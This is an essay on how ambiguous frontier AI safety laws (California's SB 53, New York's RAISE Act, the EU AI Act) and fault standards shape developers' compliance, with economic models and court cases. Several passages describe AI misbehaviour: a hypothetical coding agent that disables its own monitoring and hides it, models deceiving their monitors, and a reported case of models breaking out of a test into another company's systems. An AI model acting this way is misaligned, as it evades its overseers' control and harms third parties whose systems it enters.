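# Liability for AI Developers When the Governing Safety Rules Are Ambiguous

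## Why frontier AI safety duties are unclear

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. Laws in California, New York and the European Union place safety duties on the companies that develop them. These duties mostly concern catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The laws are new, and much of their wording has no settled meaning yet.

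A developer therefore has to decide for itself whether to read a duty narrowly or broadly. If a court later rejects that reading, whether the developer is punished depends largely on the fault standard, meaning the state of mind or lack of care that the government must show before it can punish a violation.

### The duties in three laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), came into force in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

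Large developers have the heaviest duty. Each must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how the company assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the capability thresholds the company watches for, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from models it uses only internally. A catastrophic risk is, in short, a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

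Every frontier developer must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks.

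New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in amended form in March 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It copies much of California's SB 53 nearly word for word, as the law firm Cooley shows in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, differs from SB 53 in small ways that matter for interpretation. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. New York also lets its Department of Financial Services make rules under the act (Davis Polk, 2026), so the department can clarify unclear terms. California gave its own agency no comparable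 power.

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the rough European counterpart of frontier models. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice, write a safety framework under it, and use their adherence to show that they comply with the Act. The Act has no close match for the American ban on misleading public statements, though providers can be fined for giving the Commission misleading information.

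### Four sources of ambiguity

Some of the uncertainty comes from vague wording. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident, and three involve harm that has already happened: theft of or tampering with model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. Only the fourth can cover a near miss. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

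Nobody can apply that phrase mechanically. It does not specify the baseline for the increase, which could be the risk the day before or the risk the developer had assumed when it released the model. Including the definition of catastrophic risk also brings in materiality three times, so the developer must look for a material increase in a material risk of a material contribution to disaster. Suppose a coding agent switches off its own monitoring to finish a job faster, then hides the fact. On a narrow reading, the developer has nothing to report because no plausible path runs from this episode to 50 deaths. A broad reading requires a report because evading the developer's control is one of the listed routes to catastrophe, and the model has just shown that it can do so. Both readings are reasonable. The Institute for Law & AI, in *Recommended Amendments to California’s AI Incident Reporting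 Provisions* (2026), calls this a judgment that a developer cannot make with confidence, yet New York adopted the same phrase.

The EU has a different problem with incidents. Herbosch (2026) points out in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the AI Act requires providers of models to report every "serious incident" but defines that term only for systems. A model is essentially a set of trained weights, and a system is a model that someone has set up for particular uses. The Act began as a law about systems, and legislators added the part on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of EU law on fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

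It is unclear whether a provider must report that its model broke into another company's servers if the breach caused no deaths or physical damage. Herbosch notes that "property", at least for AI systems, appears to mean physical objects, and on that reading the provider has no duty to report. The Commission takes a broader view in its guidelines on models, which list "serious cybersecurity breaches" as serious incidents, and the Code of Practice has similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but the broad reading looks stronger because the Commission alone enforces the model rules and the EU's top court interprets provisions by their purpose and context as well as their words. A provider still has some basis for relying on the literal text. The Commission's first guidance on serious incidents, a draft published in September 2025, did not settle the question because it covered high-risk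 systems and not the duty for models (European Commission, 2025). California avoided this problem by defining property as "tangible or intangible property".

A duty can also be clear and still leave a developer unsure whether it applies. SB 53 sets a specific computing threshold of 10^26 operations, but outside analysts have disagreed about which developers have crossed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had done so by October 2025. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the threshold several orders of magnitude above any current model. Carnegie's account is more likely to be right, but developers rarely publish their computing totals, so outsiders have to rely on estimates.

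The developer knows how much computing it used, but it may not know which computing counts toward its total. SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. It is unclear whether that includes the computing behind a large model whose outputs the developer used to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. New York's original act expressly covered distilled models, but the amended act dropped the clause, so a developer can argue from the deletion that a distilled model starts its count from zero. The question will matter more as training becomes more efficient. The Institute for Law & AI expects models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations to outperform today's frontier models in the near future.

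Safety laws also differ in how clearly they cover models that never leave the company. SB 53 explicitly covers internal use if the model is over the threshold. According to Herbosch, the EU Act essentially applies to models "placed on the EU market", and it is uncertain whether it covers models still in development or used only internally. Some argue that a model intended for the market must comply from the start of its development, with enforcement beginning only at launch, but this argument hardly applies to a model the company never intends to sell. In July 2026, OpenAI models, including one not meant for release, broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, while Californian officials said that the incident fell below their state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident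 Reporting Regimes*.

An unusual source of ambiguity is that developers write some of their own duties. SB 53 penalizes a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", but leaves the content of that framework almost entirely to the developer. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted shortly before the bill passed that it prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. There is a case for giving developers this discretion. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice, that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and they expect government bodies to verify the companies' claims. They also say California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be.

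A company writes its own safety framework, decides what the wording means when a release date is near, and can change it without anyone's approval. After a material change it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so an amendment can be in effect for weeks before the public reads it. A developer also has some reason to draft loosely, because it is easier to prove that someone broke a precise promise. OpenAI and its critics disagreed over wording of this sort in 2026, after the release of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In contract law, courts can read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but whether they would treat a frontier AI framework that way is an open question. The legislature directed courts to construe SB 53 liberally, in line with its purposes, but a company's framework is not part of the act.

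California may yet write the safety standards itself. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The recommendations released in November, which are still proposals, would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

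### Rules, standards and kinds of doubt

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, sets out in advance exactly what is required. Under a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, a judge decides afterwards what the law required. The frontier AI laws mix the two. The 10^26 threshold and the 72-hour deadline are rules. New York's original act contained a pure standard, a ban on deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the legislature removed it in the amendments. The phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" is also a standard. It is part of the trigger for a reporting duty, so a developer has only days to apply it.

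Rules become outdated and miss cases. Carnegie gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models fell below the computing threshold although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Standards adapt better, but a developer may learn what a standard requires only after it has acted. The Institute for Law & AI wants California to make incident reporting more rule-like by listing observable events that developers must report whether or not harm follows, such as an autonomous cyberattack by a model or a model's circumvention of its developer's controls. In its safety framework, a company can choose a rule, such as never releasing a model above a given test score without a named safeguard, or a standard, such as providing safeguards appropriate to the risk.

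Legal uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about enforcement. A developer facing legal uncertainty may know exactly what its model did but not whether the law counts it as an incident. When the facts are uncertain, its engineers cannot tell whether the model deceived them or had a bug. When only enforcement is uncertain, the developer is sure of the facts and the law but doubts that anyone will catch a violation. Further testing can resolve factual uncertainty, but it cannot settle what "property" means in the AI Act. A developer that acted on a plausible reading of an unclear duty sometimes has a defense, while one that gambled on escaping notice does not. In practice, these uncertainties overlap. For example, deciding whether a deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe takes scientific evidence about the increase and a legal judgment about how large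 an increase counts as "material".

### The ladder of fault

If a developer reads its reporting duty narrowly and does not report an incident, and a court later holds that the law required a report, the consequences for the developer depend on how strict the law's fault standard is.

- Under strict liability the developer pays, however careful and sincere it was.
- Under negligence it pays if a reasonable developer would have taken more care.
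- Under recklessness it pays if it went ahead despite a substantial and unjustifiable risk of breaking the law, though courts differ on whether it must have been aware of that risk.
- Under a knowledge standard it pays only if it knew, which in some statutes means knowing that it was breaking the law and in many others means only knowing the facts.

Many statutes use the word "willful" instead. Willfulness covers knowing violations of the law and, under some civil statutes, reckless ones too.

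The more fault the law requires for liability, the more often a developer can read a duty narrowly, turn out to be wrong, and owe nothing. Others then bear the loss. For example, if nobody reports a warning sign, the state cannot act on it, and the people near the next incident carry the risk. Strict liability moves the loss back to the developer, which may respond by sending the regulator many trivial reports or by writing a safety framework that promises as little as possible. Lawmakers should therefore consider, for each duty, who bears the loss when a developer misreads it.

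## How uncertainty about a rule changes what a developer does

A developer facing strict liability may not take extra care when a rule's wording is vague. Calfee and Craswell (1985) showed in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* that a vague legal limit can lead a firm to take too much care or too little, even if the firm is risk-neutral and courts are unbiased.

### Two opposite pushes

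Let x be the amount of risk a developer leaves in place. A developer that reads its duty narrowly picks a higher x than one that reads it broadly. Leaving risk in place saves the developer time and money, a gain of B(x), and causes expected harm L(x) to other people. Both rise with x, but the gains taper off while the harm accelerates. B′(x) and L′(x) are the changes in gain and harm from one more unit of risk. The best level of risk for society is x*, where these changes are equal, so B′(x*) = L′(x*).

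If the law set a clear limit at x* and made violators pay for the harm they caused, the developer would stop right at the limit. Stopping earlier would give up gains without reducing its liability, and going further would make it pay for all the harm, which would cost more than it gained from the extra risk.

Suppose the developer must choose x before it knows where a court will set the legal limit. It knows only F(x), the chance that a court will find x unlawful, which rises with x. If a court does find x unlawful, the developer pays for all the harm, L(x). Its expected payoff is therefore B(x) − F(x)·L(x).

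Taking slightly more risk earns the developer B′. It also raises the damages the developer would owe if it lost, which it discounts by the chance of losing (F·L′), and it makes losing more likely (F′·L). At x*, where B′ equals L′, the net effect of one more unit of risk on the developer's payoff is

[1 − F(x*)]·L′(x*) − F′(x*)·L(x*)

If this is positive, the developer gains by taking more risk than is best for society, so it undercomplies; if it is negative, the developer gains by taking less, so it overcomplies.

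The chance of escaping liability pushes a developer toward undercompliance. If there is a 40% chance that a court will not hold the developer liable, the developer ignores 40% of any extra harm. Theft is underdeterred in the same way when thieves expect to escape punishment.

The second term, which older models of deterrence mostly left out, pushes developers toward overcompliance. A developer found liable pays for all the harm it caused, including the harm it would have caused while staying within the law. This is true even if it only slightly exceeded the legal limit, so a small reduction in risk near that limit is very valuable to the developer because it makes a finding of liability less likely.

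This second push disappears if a losing developer pays only for the harm it caused beyond what it would have caused at the legal limit. A slight violation then creates almost no liability, so there is no sudden jump in liability to avoid. The expression reduces to [1 − F(x*)]·L′(x*), which is never negative, so vagueness can only lead to undercompliance.

Calfee and Craswell note that when courts know what harm a lawful actor would have caused, they often limit damages to the harm beyond that amount. When a negligent party's conduct affects the probability of a single accident, courts sometimes charge that party for the whole accident. An AI catastrophe would probably be the second kind of case, since nobody could say which of the deaths would have happened anyway at a lawful level of risk.

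### An invented example

As a made-up example, suppose a developer operating at level x gains B = 10x − x²/2 and causes other people an expected harm of L = x²/2. Then B′ = 10 − x and L′ = x, which are equal at x* = 5, the best level for society. At that level the developer gains 37.5 and the expected harm to others is 12.5.

Suppose the legal limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between 4 and 6, and its average, 5, is the right limit. For x in this range, the probability that the limit is below x is F(x) = (x − 4)/2, and the developer's payoff is 10x + x²/2 − x³/4. The payoff is highest at x ≈ 4.38, which is below 5, so the developer overcomplies.

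If the limit could lie anywhere from 0 to 10, then F(x) = x/10 and the payoff is 10x − x²/2 − x³/20. The payoff peaks at x ≈ 5.49, so the developer undercomplies even though the limit is still 5 on average. In this example, the developer switches from overcomplying to undercomplying when the band is 5 units wide. A small cut in risk greatly reduces the chance of losing when the band is narrow, but the reduction shrinks as the band widens, and the developer starts to gamble.

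| Where the limit may lie | What the developer pays if it loses | Risk it chooses | Chance it loses | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 5 | All the harm | 5 | 0% | 37.5 |
| 4 to 6 | All the harm | 4.38 | 19% | 32.4 |
| 0 to 10 | All the harm | 5.49 | 55% | 31.6 |
| 4 to 6 | Only the excess harm | 5.58 | 79% | 37.1 |
| 0 to 10 | Only the excess harm | 6.18 | 62% | 34.8 |
| 4 to 6 | A fixed fine of 10 | 10 | 100% | 40 |

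The example also shows why larger damages are not a general cure. The textbook remedy when offenders might escape liability is to divide the penalty by the probability of having to pay it. At x = 5 a court has a 50% chance of finding a violation, so damages would double. In the narrow band, doubling them moves a developer that was already too cautious at 4.38 down to 4, where a court cannot find a violation. In the wide band, it overcorrects, moving the developer from 5.49 to about 4.34, which is too cautious.

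The multiplier that leaves the developer no incentive to move away from x* is L′/(F·L′ + F′·L). This is about 0.57 in the narrow band and 1.33 in the wide one. A multiplier of 2 is right only if the developer owes just the excess harm.

### Fixed fines and caps

Regulators often charge a flat fine, K, that doesn't depend on the harm. The developer's payoff is then B(x) − K·F(x). Calfee and Craswell show that setting K = L′(x*)/F′(x*) should make a developer choose x*. With this fine, one more unit of risk at x* raises the developer's expected fine by as much as it raises the harm to others.

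In the narrow band the formula gives a fine of 5 / 0.5 = 10. At x = 5 the developer pays the fine half the time and expects to keep 32.5. It does better by ignoring the law and choosing x = 10, where it pays the fine for certain and keeps 40. Other people then bear a harm of 50.

The formula fails here because it considers only small changes around x = 5. Above 6, the developer is certain to be fined, and taking more risk does not increase the fine. Calfee and Craswell avoid a similar problem in their main model by assuming that the odds do not fall too sharply above the most likely limit. A band that ends abruptly at 6 violates that assumption.

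No other flat fine works in the narrow band either. With any fine below 18, the developer chooses x = 10, and with any fine above 18, it chooses 4. If the limit were clearly 5, any fine above 12.5 would keep the developer at 5. The vague limit therefore takes a larger fine to change the developer's behavior, and the developer then goes past 5. The formula does work in the wide band, where it gives a fine of 50 and the developer chooses 5.

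Capped penalties have the same weakness. Suppose the developer in the narrow band must pay for all the harm it causes, up to a set maximum. If the maximum is below about 17.6, the developer does best to choose x = 10 and pay the maximum. SB 53 caps the penalty for each violation, so the cap's effect on each duty depends on what a developer would gain by ignoring that duty altogether. A modest cap may be enough for a reporting duty that takes a few days of staff time, but it may do very little when complying means holding back a model for months.

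### Does clearer law bring more compliance?

Calfee and Craswell measure compliance against x*, the ideal level, but in most fields nobody knows what that level is. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov 2017) makes this complaint about tax law, where a company's treatment can depend on whether it has "substantial business activities" in a country and no theory gives the ideal amount. Raskolnikov therefore measures compliance by the probability that a court or regulator would uphold the firm's position. The problem is at least as bad for frontier AI, where nobody can say how much catastrophic risk a developer should leave in place.

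With that change, much of the ambiguity goes away. Raskolnikov reran Calfee and Craswell's simulations, including one in which the possible legal limits form a bell curve around a best level of 500. When the curve was extremely narrow, the firm chose 497 and was almost certain to be within the law. With a standard deviation of 100, it chose 407 and had an 82% chance of being within the law. At 400, it chose 500 and had a 50% chance, and at 1,000, it chose 626 and had a 45% chance. As the curve widened, the firm moved from caution to risk-taking, but its chance of being within the law kept falling. The invented example shows the same pattern, with chances of 100%, 81% and 45% as the band widens.

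Raskolnikov acknowledges that these are simulations, not a proof. The pattern held when he replaced the bell curve with three other shapes. In nine of Calfee and Craswell's forty scenarios with symmetric odds, the pattern broke down over part of the range. In those nine, the law was so uncertain that a firm ignoring it completely might get away with it and a firm doing everything possible might still lose. Raskolnikov sets them aside as unrealistic, which seems fair for a tax test that lawyers partly agree on, but less obviously fair for a safety framework when nobody yet agrees how detailed it must be. Laboratory experiments have tested whether people respond to vague rules as these models predict.

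Firms leave a margin when a rule is unclear, but in Raskolnikov's simulations the margin is usually too small to make up for the uncertainty. He says regulators are mistaken when they assume, as they often do, that firms stay well within the limits of an unclear rule. He also expects the market for legal advice to weaken compliance further over time.

His case is strongest for people who care about legality itself. For safeguards against catastrophe, the remaining risk matters more, and moderate vagueness can reduce it. In the bell-curve simulation, the firm facing uncertainty with a standard deviation of 100 left less risk in place (407) than the firm that knew exactly where the line was (497), even though it was more likely to be breaking the law. A lawmaker who thinks the official limit is too lenient therefore has some reason to keep it vague, but one who thinks the limit is about right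 does not.

Firms nearly always want clarity, and Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, offer an explanation that doesn't assume firms are risk-averse. Enforcers tend to pursue the worst offenders, so a firm that falls far short of the standard is more likely to face action than one that barely misses it. But a firm that far exceeds the standard gains nothing over one that barely meets it.

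Vagueness can raise a firm's expected penalty even when the regulator's average demand stays the same. Suppose a firm captures 60% of its waste. If the regulator certainly wants 70%, the firm is 10 points short. If the regulator is equally likely to want 50% or 90%, the firm either complies or is 30 points short, an average shortfall of 15 points. Its expected penalty rises by half. The same thing happens when the size of the penalty grows with the shortfall.

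Vague rules can leave firms worse off, which may be why three-quarters of 2,580 businesses in a Grant Thornton survey said they would accept higher taxes in return for clearer rules on tax planning. But that loss does not show that firms take more care when the law is clear. Extra vagueness may lead a firm to take slightly more care or slightly less. Under targeted enforcement, a firm that falls just short of the standard faces almost no penalty, so it has less reason to overcomply. AI companies' requests for clearer rules are therefore weak evidence about whether clearer rules would make them safer.

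The paper also shows that a firm indifferent to risk loses nothing from being unsure how often inspectors will come or how large the penalty will be, as long as the averages stay the same, and that an agency that wants to keep firms uncertain can be secretive about its inspections while being clear about the law.

The result also reverses when a firm needs advance permission and the agency approves only proposals that exceed the standard by a comfortable margin. Vagueness then helps the firm, because a very strict interpretation harms it no more than a strict one, while a very lenient one gets it approved. A developer that needed a license before releasing a model might therefore prefer loosely worded conditions.

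### The case for some vagueness

Other economists argue that a bit of uncertainty improves the law because it sorts firms in ways that a clear rule cannot. *Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) uses the example of an EU competition rule that exempts certain agreements between firms with market shares below 30%. Suppose firm A has a 25% share and would gain little from such an agreement, while firm B has a 35% share and would gain a great deal. If market shares were easy to measure, A would go ahead and B would not, even if society would prefer the reverse.

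In practice the regulator's estimate of a firm's share is noisy, so firm A now risks a penalty and decides the agreement is not worth it, while firm B might escape a penalty and goes ahead. The regulator cannot see how much either firm stands to gain, but the uncertainty makes each firm act on what it knows about its own gain.

Lang proves that, in the model, a small amount of uncertainty about a rule always raises welfare, but a large amount may not. In one example with invented numbers, the best level of uncertainty raised welfare by 30% to 305%. Lang also concedes that vagueness can make enforcers less accountable and lead firms to waste money on gathering evidence.

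The argument doesn't apply well to catastrophic risk. It depends on a firm's gain from an action sometimes exceeding the average harm the action does. Here, that would mean a developer's profit from skipping a safeguard could exceed the expected harm of a catastrophe. That could be true of a safeguard that does almost nothing, but it's a bad assumption to build into the general rule.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, make a different argument about firms with unequal costs of care. Under a clear common standard, nearly every firm takes exactly the minimum care required, including firms that could do far more at low cost. If the standard is slightly uncertain, firms with low costs take more care and firms with high costs take less, which is roughly what an ideal law would require of each. They call this effect smoothing.

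The second effect, projection, occurs because a firm told to take "reasonable" care judges what is reasonable partly from its own situation. A firm that finds testing cheap assumes that others do too, so it expects a demanding standard and tests more.

As with Lang's screen, the effect depends on how much uncertainty there is. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's smoothing model, a tiny amount makes things worse because firms take too much care, a moderate amount brings the total cost of accidents almost down to the ideal, and a large amount weakens everyone's incentive to take care.

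In this account, vague rules are attractive mainly because they spare the government from learning about thousands of different firms. But only a few companies build frontier models, so a regulator could study each one and write requirements to fit.

Projection can also have perverse effects. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci give the example of a law against "abnormally dangerous" activities, where each firm may treat its own level of danger as normal and so underestimate its chance of a penalty. SB 53's reporting trigger is similar because it leaves open the baseline for "materially increased" risk. A developer whose models often deceive its monitors may come to see another episode as nothing new, while a developer with better-behaved models would report it. The companies with the most to report would then read the duty most narrowly. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci add that the effect could also be perverse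 if firms tend to confuse what is legal with what suits them.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Calfee and Craswell's basic model assumes that the firm is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about average outcomes, and that it knows its odds of being held liable at every level of risk. Both assumptions are questionable for AI developers.

Estimating the odds is the bigger difficulty. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so lawyers have no line of decisions from which to estimate F. Raskolnikov observes that lawyers are usually confident when they put a client's chances at 95%, while a lawyer who says 50% may admit that it could be 40% or 60%. He writes that research on how firms respond to such uncertain odds has barely begun. Most disputed readings of the AI laws fall in this uncertain middle range. In the example with made-up numbers, a band 2 units wide led to too much care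 and a band 10 units wide led to too little, and nobody knows how wide the real band is for a phrase like "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A developer that is not risk neutral may take more care or less. Calfee and Craswell show that a firm that dislikes risk leans further toward overcompliance when it might owe all the harm. Executives who fear a public finding against the company could behave the same way. But a company can't pay more than it owns. A disaster could cost far more than its developer is worth, and beyond that point the developer's own losses stop growing, as they do under a capped fine.

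The push toward overcompliance also depends on the chance of losing rising with the risk taken. That assumption is natural for a factory whose smoke everyone can see, but much less so for a duty to report incidents, because a company that keeps quiet also keeps the regulator from learning about the incident. If reading the duty more narrowly leaves the chance of getting caught unchanged, F′ is zero and so is the second term. If it lowers that chance, the second term changes sign, and both terms push toward undercompliance.

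In a version of Raskolnikov's model with uncertain detection, rational firms ignore the law once the chance of scrutiny falls below about 10%. Real taxpayers in that position are often far more careful, and he concedes that the model cannot explain why. The model therefore probably overstates how readily AI companies would ignore the law, but it suggests that whistleblowers and outside audits matter more for reporting duties than precise wording does.

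A developer that loosens the promises in its safety framework shifts the whole range of possible limits upward. Calfee and Craswell show that, under damages for excess harm, such a shift always raises the risk a firm takes, though usually by less than the shift. The same holds under full damages unless the probability of a limit falls steeply above the most likely one. A company that relaxes its framework would therefore take more risk while also being further inside its own rules than before.

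All of these models also treat any wrong reading of the rule as a violation, but many laws excuse a wrong reading if it was reasonable. This changes F, because the chance of punishment stays near zero for every reading a court would call reasonable and jumps where readings become unreasonable. A developer then has little reason to avoid the middle of the legal uncertainty and a strong reason to look for the narrowest reading that still counts as reasonable.

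## Recklessness and willfulness when the law has more than one reading

Whether a wrong but reasonable reading excuses a company depends on which statute it misread. The US Supreme Court has adopted two main rules. Under the reasonable-reading defense, a company that acts on an objectively reasonable reading is not reckless, whatever it believed. Under the actual-belief test, fault depends on what the company believed about the law when it acted.

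### Safeco and the reasonable-reading defense

The defense comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007). The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a company that takes an "adverse action" against a consumer because of a credit report to notify the consumer. For insurers, adverse actions include an "increase in any charge" for insurance. Safeco used credit reports to set premiums for new customers and charged some of them more than its best rate. It did not notify them, because it read "increase" to mean a rise from an earlier price, which a new customer does not have.

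Customers could recover only their actual losses for a negligent violation, but for a willful one, each could claim up to $1,000 without proving any loss, and perhaps punitive damages. The Court rejected Safeco's argument that a violation is willful only when the company knows it is breaking the law. In civil statutes, "willful" generally covers reckless violations too, though in criminal statutes it usually requires knowledge that the conduct is unlawful.

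The Court also held that Safeco had misread the Act, because a first premium can count as an increase if it is higher than what the customer would have paid had the insurer ignored the credit score. But the misreading was not reckless. In civil law, Justice Souter wrote, recklessness means running an unjustifiably high risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known". A company is reckless about a statute only if it ran a substantially greater risk of breaking the law than a merely careless reading would carry.

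Safeco's conduct fell well short of recklessness. The Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't state a baseline for measuring an increase, so the company's reading had some basis in the text, and the trial judge had accepted it. No appeals court had ruled on the question, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, had issued no authoritative guidance. The customers could cite only a staff letter that was, by its own terms, informal and not binding. SB 53 has a similar gap, since it states no baseline for "materially increased catastrophic risk."

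The customers argued that a company acting in bad faith should lose this protection. The Court rejected that argument in a footnote. It wrote that where the text and the guidance allow more than one reasonable reading, a company that adopts one of them is not a knowing or reckless violator, "whatever their subjective intent may have been". Because of this footnote, the Safeco defense covers a company that thinks its own reading is probably wrong, as well as one that makes an honest mistake.

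The defense removes the penalties for willfulness, but a customer can still sue for actual losses if the misreading was negligent. The Court did not say whether Safeco's was. It also left open whether relying on a lawyer's advice is a defense in itself. The appeals court had protected a company only if it had tried diligently and in good faith to meet its obligations and had arrived at a tenable reading. The Supreme Court dropped the requirement of diligence and good faith.

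Justices Thomas and Alito objected that the Court did not need to decide what "increase" meant, because Safeco's reading was reasonable whether or not it was correct. The objection is logical, but following it would have left the law unclear. After the ruling, insurers could no longer call Safeco's reading reasonable. If a court stops once it finds a reading reasonable, the next company can adopt the same reading and raise the same defense.

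### Defenses that lawyers find later

A company's lawyers may come up with a reasonable reading of a rule only after the company has acted. The Supreme Court addressed this problem in a patent case, *Halo Electronics v. Pulse Electronics* (2016). Judges may raise damages for patent infringement to as much as three times the patent owner's loss. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, had allowed this only if the infringer acted despite an objectively high likelihood of infringing. A reasonable defense at trial ruled out increased damages, even if the infringer had not known of the defense when it copied the product.

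One of the two cases before the Court involved devices surgeons use to spray and clean tissue. A jury found that Zimmer had willfully infringed Stryker's patents and awarded $70 million in lost profits. The trial judge noted testimony that Zimmer had all but told its designers to copy Stryker's products, and tripled the damages to more than $228 million. The Federal Circuit removed the increase because Zimmer had raised reasonable defenses at trial.

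The Supreme Court rejected the Federal Circuit's test. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that it let someone who plundered a patent escape "solely on the strength of his attorney's ingenuity". Courts generally judge culpability by what a person knew at the time. Roberts wrote that Safeco was consistent with this principle because its recklessness standard concerned what the insurer knew or had reason to know when it acted. He set aside Safeco's footnote on bad faith because patent law had long treated bad faith as a separate reason to increase damages.

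Halo still reserves extra damages for egregious cases and leaves them to the judge's discretion. Ordinary patent damages require no fault, so an infringer who acted in good faith pays for the harm but owes no extra damages. Under many frontier AI duties, by contrast, the penalty is the main sanction, and there may be no injured party to compensate.

Justice Breyer, concurring, worried about the cost of making companies check for patent infringement. More than 2.5 million patents were in force, and a lawyer's opinion on just one could cost up to $100,000. A small firm that feared triple damages might drop a lawful product. Congress had already provided that failing to consult a lawyer cannot be used to prove willful infringement. Breyer's concern applies much less to large frontier developers, which can afford the advice and have only a few statutes to read.

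### SuperValu and the actual-belief test

The False Claims Act punishes anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim for payment to the federal government. The penalty is three times the government's loss plus civil fines. The Act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether the information is true.

Medicare and Medicaid, the government health insurance programs, capped what they paid pharmacies for certain drugs at the "usual and customary" price. After Walmart cut its prices, SuperValu and Safeway started discount programs but kept reporting their higher retail prices. According to Midpage's case summary, *United States ex rel. Schutte v. Supervalu Inc* (2023), whistleblowers alleged that both companies had received notices that "usual and customary" meant the discounted price, had believed this themselves, and had taken steps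 to hide the discounts.

The lower courts never weighed those allegations because they thought Safeco decided the case. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that the pharmacies' actual beliefs did not matter because their reading was objectively reasonable and no authoritative guidance had warned them against it.

In June 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023), Justice Thomas's opinion relied on the common law of fraud, which focuses on what defendants "thought and believed". A company can know that its claim is false even when a phrase is ambiguous, because it may have learned the correct meaning from someone or worked it out.

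The Court set out three ways for the whistleblowers to prove their case. They could show that the company actually knew the prices it reported were not its usual and customary ones, that it was aware of a substantial risk of this and intentionally avoided finding out, or that it was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of this and submitted the claims anyway. To be at fault, a company must therefore be aware of a serious risk that its reading is wrong, but it need not be certain.

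In SuperValu, the Court did not decide what "usual and customary" means, or whether a company is reckless under the False Claims Act if it fails to notice an obvious risk. It told judges to interpret each statute's fault terms in context, so Safeco still governs the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and courts could follow either decision when another statute punishes "willful" violations. The Congressional Research Service thinks judges may extend SuperValu to laws that use the same three terms, especially if those laws also draw on the common law of fraud.

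The pharmacies also argued that the Act covers only false statements of fact, and that a price based on a legal interpretation is a statement about law. The Court replied that a reported price also conveys facts about what customers paid, so it did not have to decide whether the Act covers purely legal statements. Similarly, a developer's public assurance that it follows its safety framework both describes what the company did and depends on how the company interprets its own promises.

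### Proving what a company believed

SuperValu's case began in 2011 and reached a jury in 2025. The company argued that nobody had defined "usual and customary" during the years in question, and its employees testified that they had not thought price-matched sales set the usual price, according to Winston & Strawn's *Federal Jury Finds No Liability for SuperValu in FCA Case*. The jury found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims, but also that the claims had cost the government nothing. SuperValu won because the judge had instructed the jury that the whistleblowers must prove damages (Arnold & Porter, *No Cause for Concern*, 2025). Both sides have appealed. The verdict shows that whistleblowers can prove what a company believed even when its employees deny it, although in this case it took fourteen years.

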